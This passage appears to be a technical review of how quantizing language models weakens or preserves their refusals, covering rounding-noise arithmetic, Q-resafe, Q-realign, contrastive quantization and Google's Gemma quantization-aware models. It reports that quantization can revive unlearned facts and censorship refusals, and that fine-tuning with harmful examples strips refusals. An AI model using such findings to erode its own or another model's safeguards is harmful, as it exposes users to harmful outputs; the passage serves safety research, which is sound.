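Four of the five rounded weights are the same as before refusal training. The other moves by 0.02, five times as far as it should, so rounding adds noise but keeps the average change at 0.02/5 = 0.004.

The noise in a single weight has a standard deviation of √(0.004 × 0.016) = 0.008, twice the change itself. Over many weights, the noise becomes small relative to the combined change. If 4,096 weights all move by 0.004 in the direction that favours refusal, and each multiplies an input of 1, their combined effect is about 16.4. The noise from the jumps has a standard deviation of √4096 × 0.008 ≈ 0.5.

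#### When the change can still get lost

The change survives on average, but other rounding errors can drown it out. With s = 0.02, ordinary rounding error has a standard deviation of s/√12 = 0.0058 per weight, or 0.37 for the sum of 4,096 weights. Here is how that compares with refusal training of different strengths:

| Change per weight | Weights that round differently | Combined effect of refusal training | Typical rounding error in the sum |
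|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 20% | 16.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.05% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

In the last two rows, rounding error could cancel the effect of refusal training or add to it. Some quantized copies of such a model would refuse less and others more, rather than steadily reverting to pretrained behaviour. Kaya found this pattern when comparing real rounding errors with their mirror image.

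Averaging also fails if the change affects very few weights. With the numbers in the five-weight example, a change confined to ten weights has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of disappearing completely, and a change to one weight has an 80% chance. The second hypothesis would therefore be more plausible if the first were true.

Rounding can also erase a change if the weights were already on the quantization grid before training, as they are when someone merges a QLoRA adapter into its 4-bit base and rounds again. Chat models trained at 16 bits don't have this problem.

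### Evidence that quantized models revert

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, built a quantization method around the idea of reversion. It starts from OSTQuant, which scales and rotates the weights before rounding so that they fit the grid better. Their method chooses the scaling and rotation to minimize

L = KL(p_tuned ‖ p_quant) − α · KL(p_pre ‖ p_quant).

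KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term pulls the quantized model's predictions towards those of the instruction-tuned model, using the 500 tokens to which the tuned model assigns the highest probabilities. The second term pushes the quantized model's predictions away from those of the pretrained model, using the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the tuned and pretrained models.

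The method needs no safety data, only 128 samples of Wikipedia text. For Llama-2-7B it took 26 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 22 for OSTQuant alone. Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than the weight-only rounding in most safety studies. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Perplexity | Average accuracy on 11 general tasks | SafetyBench score |
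|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 16-bit | 6.14 | 67.2% | 50.3% |
| Instruction-tuned, 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Round-to-nearest | 118.39 | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| Contrastive method | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1% |

The quantized models seem to have become slightly worse in general, including on safety questions, rather than reverting to their pretrained versions. OSTQuant's SafetyBench score is consistent with reversion, because it falls between those of the tuned and pretrained models, but its other results are not. The pretrained model has the lowest perplexity, so reversion should lower perplexity. With OSTQuant, perplexity instead rose from 7.23 to 8.29, and general accuracy fell below that of both 16-bit models. Perplexity also moved away from the pretrained value in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B.

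Models quantized with round-to-nearest and GPTQ scored well below even the pretrained model on safety. Their perplexity shows that rounding had broken them, and they were probably close to guessing, so their safety scores are not evidence for or against reversion.

Within the same framework, the contrastive loss gave the highest SafetyBench score, 60.1%, compared with 58.0% for ordinary KL and 57.2% for minimizing the squared output error. But pushing a model away from its pretrained version exaggerates whatever instruction tuning taught, which could raise the safety score even if rounding had not moved the model back toward that version.

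The gain over OSTQuant was also smaller on Llama-2-7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2-7B (0.3 points), both within the margin of error of about 1.3 points for SafetyBench's 11,435 questions. Some of the 2.6-point gain on Llama-3.1-8B could be luck, because the final settings were the ones that gave this loss its highest safety score among several values of α and several token counts. SafetyBench tests knowledge about safety rather than refusals, but Wee and colleagues also report that their Qwen2-7B variant was the most robust of those tested against harmful requests from AdvBench.

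#### Unlearned facts and removed censorship

Stronger evidence for reversion comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget sensitive information. Wee and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) that, after quantization, models recovered up to 83% of what they had supposedly forgotten.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) reported a similar reversal in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. Perplexity, an AI search company, had fine-tuned a DeepSeek model to remove Chinese government censorship and released it as R1-1776. At full precision the model answered questions on censored topics, but a quantized version refused some of them again.

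These reversals can happen if the training changed the weights very little, as in the last row of the earlier table, or changed only a few of them. Developers of unlearning methods have a reason to keep changes small, because they want to remove one body of knowledge and leave the rest intact.

Quantization made R1-1776 refuse more. If rounding tends to undo a model's latest training, quantization should make a model refuse more if it was last trained to comply, and comply more if it was last trained to refuse. There is no reason to expect general damage to change direction with the training history, so this pattern would distinguish the two explanations. One model is not enough to establish it, since random rounding errors could also have made R1-1776 refuse more.

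### Random errors and a sharp safety boundary

If rounding mostly adds noise, that alone doesn't explain why it would make models less safe on average. *Aligned but Fragile* suggests that refusal training leaves a model close to a sharp boundary, where small deviations make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. It cites earlier findings that even random noise in the weights can weaken refusals.

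The paper measures this fragility with a robustness gap,

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

where f is the alignment loss, v is random noise and ρ sets its size. For small ρ, the gap is approximately

(ρ²/2) · tr(H),

where tr(H), the sum of the loss's second derivatives, measures its curvature. If the loss curves upward in most directions, then random errors raise it on average, even though the errors themselves average zero.

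Rounding errors have a variance of s²/12, where s is the step size, so the expected rise in the loss function is about (s²/24) · tr(H), where H is the function's Hessian. An 8-bit step is sixteen times smaller than a 4-bit step, so the rise is 256 times smaller. This would explain why most studies find almost no loss of safety at 8 bits and some at 4.

Kaya's results suggest that curvature was not the main cause in the tested models. Random errors barely changed the average rates. Halving the rounding errors of Llama-3.2-3B left slightly more than half of the shift in jailbreak compliance, but would have left a quarter if curvature were the only cause. The change looks more like Σ eᵢgᵢ, which halves when the errors are halved and can have either sign.

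*Aligned but Fragile* also proposes a remedy that a developer could apply before quantization. After ordinary refusal training, the software adds random noise to the weights, subtracts the same noise, and compares the two losses. It estimates the gradient as

[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

and moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss. Repeating this with fresh noise favours weights whose neighbours are also safe. Because the method converges slowly, the paper uses only a few such steps and concentrates them on the layers where noise or quantization does the most harm. It reports that this makes refusals more robust while preserving the original alignment.

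### What each hypothesis predicts for the two routes

The two hypotheses make different predictions about post-training quantization, but similar ones about quantization-aware training:

| Procedure | If refusals depend on a few critical weights | If rounding erases small alignment changes |
|---|---|---|
| PTQ | The loss depends on how precisely the method stores those weights. Protecting them restores refusals. | Every method with a coarse enough step moves the model towards its pretrained behaviour. |
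| QAT with the STE | Training repairs the critical weights only if the text or the teacher calls for refusals. | Small updates add up in the high-precision copy, so training can rebuild the change, under the same condition. |
| QLoRA | The frozen base has already lost precision in the critical weights. An adapter trained on harmless text has no reason to make up for it. | The frozen base has already reverted before the adapter starts to train. |

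Both hypotheses predict that quantization-aware training on harmless text will lose about as much safety as post-training quantization at the same bit width. Chen and colleagues' results for LLM-QAT fit this prediction well, since the 4-bit Llama it produced scored within half a point of AWQ's under default decoding.

Lost precision could explain the safety loss that Chen and colleagues measured with plain NF4, but not the further loss after QLoRA training or the nearly equal rates at 8 and 4 bits.

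Le's experiment is more direct evidence against erasure. The quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat refused almost every harmful request once SafeLoRA had corrected its adapter, so rounding can't have erased most of the refusal behavior encoded in the base weights.

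## Quantization with safety in the training objective

Quantization-aware training doesn't have to weaken refusals. Chen and colleagues started with a 4-bit QLoRA variant of Llama-2-7B-Chat that fulfilled 42.3% of harmful requests. They trained it further, still at 4 bits, with a new objective that rewarded it for answering as the original model would, and the rate fell to 2.4%.

The toy model of forgetting shows why the target matters. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 88% to 38% because *a* dropped while *b* got no gradient and stayed at 5. If the training text also includes harmful requests paired with refusals, *b* gets a gradient too and can rise to 7.5. The model then refuses 88% of harmful requests again, and still refuses only 0.4% of ordinary ones.

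In general, ordinary quantization-aware training minimizes L_text(ŵ), where ŵ stands for the rounded weights. A version with safety in the objective minimizes

L_text(ŵ) + μ · L_refusal(ŵ),

where μ sets how much refusals count. If rounding breaks a refusal, the second term rises, and training can correct the weights responsible.

### How Q-resafe repairs a quantized model

Q-resafe, developed by Chen and colleagues, repairs a model that has already been quantized. For each prompt x in a set, the full-precision model and the quantized model both generate a reply. Q-resafe automatically labels the full-precision model's reply as preferred (y_w) and the quantized model's reply as rejected (y_l), so nobody has to judge them. If the full-precision model is unavailable, another well-aligned model can generate the preferred replies.

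The method then applies direct preference optimization (DPO) to these pairs, with the loss

L = −log σ( β · [ log π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x) ] ).

Here π is the model under repair, π₀ is the quantized model before repair, and σ is the logistic function. The two models start identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by 30 and lowers that of the rejected reply by 70. The bracket is then 100. With β = 0.01, the value in the paper's appendix, the loss falls to 0.31.

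DPO normally discourages a model from drifting far from π₀. Here π₀ is the damaged model, so a strong constraint would hinder the repair, and a small β weakens it.

The training changes a LoRA adapter, and the software rounds the adapter's product before adding it to the quantized weights Q₀:

Q = Q₀ + Quant(AB).

A model trained with Q-resafe stays in low precision, unlike a QLoRA model with a separate 16-bit adapter. Because the training loss depends on rounded values, Q-resafe is a form of quantization-aware training.

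Every 1,000 steps, the software ranks the weights by SNIP score, selects the top 60% and uses a mask to restrict training to the matching entries of A and B. Chen and colleagues want to leave the other weights unchanged to protect the model's usefulness. But each weight's change combines one row of A with one column of B, so changing one entry of A can change a whole row of weights. The paper's main formula would confine the change to the selected weights by applying the mask to the product AB, but its published algorithm masks only the updates of A and B, so the other weights could still change.

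The paper also gives two values for the adapter's rank, 2,048 in the main text and 128 in the appendix. A rank-2,048 adapter for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 16.8 million parameters (2 × 2,048 × 4,096), as many as the layer itself.

### How well the repair worked

Chen and colleagues compared Q-resafe with ordinary DPO and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce written replies without a rejected alternative. This table gives attack success rates for 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the graphics-card hours that each repair took:

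| Variant | Before repair | SFT | DPO | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 12.4% (8.4 h) | 1.5% (9.6 h) | 1.6% (1.2 h) |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 26.9% (3.4 h) | 2.4% (3.8 h) | 2.4% (1.2 h) |

Repairing the quantized models with DPO or Q-resafe shrank the gap between the QLoRA and LLM-QAT variants from about 25 points to less than one. Supervised fine-tuning helped much less than either preference method, so most of the improvement seems to come from training against the quantized model's own replies.

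Q-resafe was no safer than ordinary DPO. The 0.1-point difference on LLM-QAT is about half a reply in 520. Q-resafe's advantage is shorter training time, though the reported hours may not be comparable. The comparison used two epochs on Alpaca, but Chen and colleagues also report 1.2 hours for Q-resafe in a separate test with one epoch on UltraChat. If they reused the time from that test, Q-resafe saves less time over DPO than the comparison shows.

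The repair also worked on models that post-training quantization had damaged:

| Format, without quantization-aware training | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| NF4 | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| FP4 (4-bit floating point) | 35.2% | 6.0% |

The repaired QLoRA variant, at 2.4%, was safer than repaired NF4, its base format. Before repair, the QLoRA variant was the less safe of the two, although the tests before and after repair may have used different settings. A ranking of quantization methods by safety can therefore depend on whether anyone repairs the models afterward.

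Q-resafe was still less effective below 4 bits. Its rate was 1.6% at 8 bits and 1.8% at 4 bits, but 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. The 2-bit model was far safer than the unrepaired 2-bit QLoRA variant (82.0%), but less safe than the original Llama.

#### Why harmless prompts could restore refusals

The 1.8% result at 4 bits came from training on UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations. If neither model refuses anything in these conversations, the preference pairs don't directly train the model to refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues don't explain how the repair then restored refusals.

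The source of the replies may matter more than the absence of refusals. Q-resafe trains the quantized model towards the original model's replies, and Fraser and colleagues found that a model's own answers did much less damage than supplied ones. Learning to answer ordinary questions as the original does may help restore other behaviour too. This is a guess, and the weaker results of repair with harmful prompts count against it.

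When Chen and colleagues repaired the 4-bit Llama with ten harmful examples, it still fulfilled 13.5% of harmful requests. The original model would refuse nearly all such prompts, so the training pairs should have taught refusal directly. The small amount of data may be one reason for the result, because the repair with harmless data appears to have used the 200,000-conversation version of UltraChat.

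The safety gain may also include some over-refusal, which Chen and colleagues' two tests of usefulness, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, aren't designed to measure.

### What selecting the weights contributed

Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that Q-resafe updates. These are the results for 4-bit Llama, trained on UltraChat for one epoch:

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | Graphics-card hours | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
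|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

The 42.2% rate comes from updating 0% of the weights, which means not repairing the model at all, and it is almost exactly the rate of the unrepaired QLoRA variant. The version without selection updates every weight and has the joint lowest rate. The paper nevertheless cites the jump to 42.2% as evidence that identifying safety-critical weights is essential.

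Updating only the selected 60% of the weights took 43% less time than updating all of them and lowered safety by 0.2 points, or about one reply in 520.

The usefulness scores also don't support the stated reason for updating only selected weights, which was to protect the model's general abilities. The MT-Bench score rose with every increase in the share of weights updated, and the fully updated model scored 7.3, above the original Llama's 6.65. Copying the original's replies shouldn't produce a higher score than the original's, so the training must have done more than undo the damage from quantization.

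Training the top 20% of weights produced 70% of the improvement, and training the top 40% produced 90%. The experiment didn't include a random selection of weights for comparison, so it doesn't establish that safety-critical weights are concentrated in a small set. Training a random 20% might work just as well, because fine-tuning can often reach the same behaviour by adjusting different weights. The tests that kept critical weights at 16 bits also lacked this comparison.

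### Realignment during post-training quantization

*Q-realign* adds a safety objective to post-training quantization. Companies often fine-tune an aligned chat model on their own data, which weakens its refusals, and then quantize the model for use. The method repairs the refusals during quantization, without further fine-tuning.

First, the software trains a simple classifier for each layer of the original aligned model to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. It uses 500 of each and holds back a fifth of them for testing. Each classifier computes a score w·h + b from the layer's average activation h. All of them classified more than 90% of the test inputs correctly. Training the classifiers for a 7-billion-weight model takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

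The software then quantizes the fine-tuned model with OmniQuant, a post-training method that learns scaling factors and clipping limits by gradient descent. The original weights don't receive updates, but changing how the software scales and clips them changes the quantized values. For a harmless input, the loss at each layer is the usual output error,

‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖².

For a harmful input, it is

λ · log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b))),

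where ĥ is the quantized model's activation. If fine-tuning has moved a harmful request to the harmless side of the boundary, with a score of −2, the loss is 2.13λ. At the boundary it is 0.69λ, and at a score of +3 it is 0.05λ. The quantizer therefore tries to keep ordinary behaviour unchanged while making harmful inputs recognizable again.

The main test fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. The harmful score is the share of harmful requests for which a trained classifier judged the reply harmful. Lower is safer:

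| Method | No harmful examples | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Average over all five mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.1% | 40.4% | 44.2% | 51.0% | 37.3% |
| SafeLoRA | 2.5% | 36.7% | 34.0% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| Panacea | 2.1% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| Lisa | 1.7% | 11.0% | 16.9% | 23.3% | 14.6% |
| PTST | 1.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 19.6% | 12.7% |
| *Q-realign* | 0.8% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 11.0% | 7.6% |

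The average also covers a mixture with 15% harmful examples. Lisa balances safety against the new task during fine-tuning, and Panacea adds a learned perturbation to the weights so the model can recover its refusals. PTST leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restores them when people use the model.

*Q-realign* had the lowest score in every column and lost little accuracy, averaging 47.2% on MMLU against 47.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. But PTST achieved 83% of *Q-realign*'s average improvement just by changing the prompt, with no extra computing time. SafeLoRA, which nearly eliminated harmful replies in Le's experiment, barely helped here, so a repair that works on one mixture of data may fail on another.

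The results carried over to other models. With 10% harmful examples, the harmful score fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took 7 GB of graphics memory and about 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

It isn't clear whether the baseline was quantized. According to the main text, the other methods stayed in floating point, but according to an appendix, the researchers applied post-training quantization to the ordinary fine-tuned model. If the appendix is right, most of the fall from 44.2% to 8.7% comes from the safety objective. Otherwise, the fall also includes the effect of rounding to 8 bits, which other studies found to be small.

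#### The same requests with different targets

*Q-realign* calibrates with 150 harmful inputs and 50 harmless ones. Cutting the share of harmful inputs from 75% to 50% made the quantized model less safe, raising its harmful score from 8.7% to 15.8%, while accuracy barely changed.

In Chen and colleagues' earlier tests, by contrast, training a QLoRA model on ten harmful requests with harmful replies raised its attack success rate to 85.3%. *Q-realign* uses similar requests but adjusts the quantized model to recognize them as harmful. The text used in quantization is therefore little guide to safety unless the training objective is also known.

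Training on the safety term alone, with 100% harmful inputs, sharply reduced the harmful score but made the model produce incoherent text, because nothing in the loss preserves ordinary replies. With 4-bit weights and activations, the harmful score also fell, to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With only the weights at 4 bits, the model stayed usable, but its harmful score was 13.6%, compared with 8.7% for 8-bit weights and activations.

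In the same experiment, ten epochs of harmless LoRA training on clean Alpaca raised the harmful score from 0% to only 3.1%. Qi and colleagues reported 16.1% after training on the same dataset, but they trained all the weights and used a different test. Compared with the 3.1-point rise, the 18 points that harmless training seems to have added in Chen and colleagues' QLoRA test look unusually high.

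Other work besides *Q-realign* has tried to build safety into quantization. *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (2025) uses a contrastive loss like the one Wee and colleagues tested, and ExSQF, from *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, adds an explicit safety term during low-precision training.

### Google's quantization-aware models

Google trains and aligns its Gemma models and releases its own quantization-aware versions. It avoids some of the obstacles that outside researchers face because it has the original training data, the finished 16-bit model and its own safety tests.

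According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google fine-tuned each model at simulated low precision, typically for 5,000 steps. It trained the models to match the 16-bit model's probabilities on text that followed the pretraining and post-training mix. This resembles the original LLM-QAT method, except that Google used its own data mix instead of text generated by the model.

This target can protect refusals directly. Suppose the training text includes a harmful request, and the 16-bit model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the token that begins a refusal, but the low-precision copy assigns it only 0.80. The gradient on that token's raw score is 0.80 − 0.97 = −0.17, so training makes the refusal more likely. The benefit depends on how often such requests occur, which isn't given in the description of the training mix.

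Gemma 3's low-precision training ran for 5,000 steps, at least 500 times as many as one pass through the ten conversations in Chen and colleagues' tests. Gemma would be at much greater risk of losing its refusals if longer training were enough to erase them, but it could keep them if the training target matters more than the length.

Google's published measurements don't show how quantization-aware training affects safety, because they include no refusal rates. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) reports that the training removed 54% of the perplexity loss from converting the models to Q4_0, a 4-bit llama.cpp format, and that the largest model's weights shrank from 54 GB to 14.1 GB.

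The same information is missing for Gemma 4. Its quantization-aware versions came out in early June 2026, according to WinBuzzer's *Google Releases Smaller Gemma 4 QAT Models for Local AI* (2026). Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* claims better overall quality than post-training quantization but gives no safety results. Kadadekar found that quality poorly predicts refusals.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Google tested the models without external safety filters and found minimal policy violations at every model size, with few unjustified refusals. The report doesn't give separate results for the 16-bit and quantized versions, so it is unclear whether the findings cover both.

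A separate result would be most useful for the phone versions of the two smallest models, which mix 2-bit and 4-bit weights and round activations to 8 bits. Google says the 2-bit weights are in specific parts that generate tokens, while the core reasoning layers keep higher precision. None of the safety studies discussed earlier tested this arrangement.

Google has since used a similar approach for a different kind of model. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers for search, so it has no refusal behavior for quantization to weaken. Google finished the full-precision model first and then trained the low-precision copy to match it, whereas an earlier model was fine-tuned with simulated low precision. The newer method took fewer resources and narrowed the quality gap on some tests. For a chat model, the same order would mean training the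 low-precision copy to match the finished, aligned model.

### Aligning and quantizing together

A developer could simulate low precision during refusal training. The preference loss would then score the rounded model's replies. If rounding turned a refusal into a harmful answer, the loss would rise, and the next updates could correct the error. Google's Gemma 3 procedure instead quantizes a model after its alignment is finished.

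A third party usually starts from finished weights too, but lacks the developer's refusal examples and the model that scored replies during reinforcement learning. It probably can't repeat the developer's safety tests either, so it may never notice if its own training text weakens refusals.

Open weights partly offset this disadvantage. Anyone who can download the 16-bit model can use it as a teacher, or have it write refusals for a list of harmful requests, as Q-resafe does. *QUASAR* (2026), a paper on quantization-aware training, lists a third-party example, a copy of Qwen3.5-4B that YoozLabs made by distillation under simulated low precision. Its safety would depend on the text YoozLabs used and on how closely the copy matched the original on harmful requests.

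Aligning a model at low precision also makes its safety loss harder to define. The usual baseline is a 16-bit model that went through the same refusal training. If refusal training happened only at low precision, no such model exists, and converting the finished weights to a 16-bit format only stores the same rounded values in more space. The developer would have to repeat the alignment at 16 bits to measure the loss.

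The safety a developer achieves at low precision may also apply to only one format. Google shares unrounded versions of its quantization-aware Gemma 4 models so that people can convert them to formats compatible with Q4_0. Training adapted those weights to Q4_0's rounding, so converting them to a format with different scales or spacing introduces new errors that the training didn't account for, which amounts to post-training quantization.

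People outside Google can make the missing comparison for Gemma 4. *QUASAR* lists public files for the 16-bit originals of the E4B and 12B models, Google's quantization-aware versions, and versions Unsloth made with post-training quantization.
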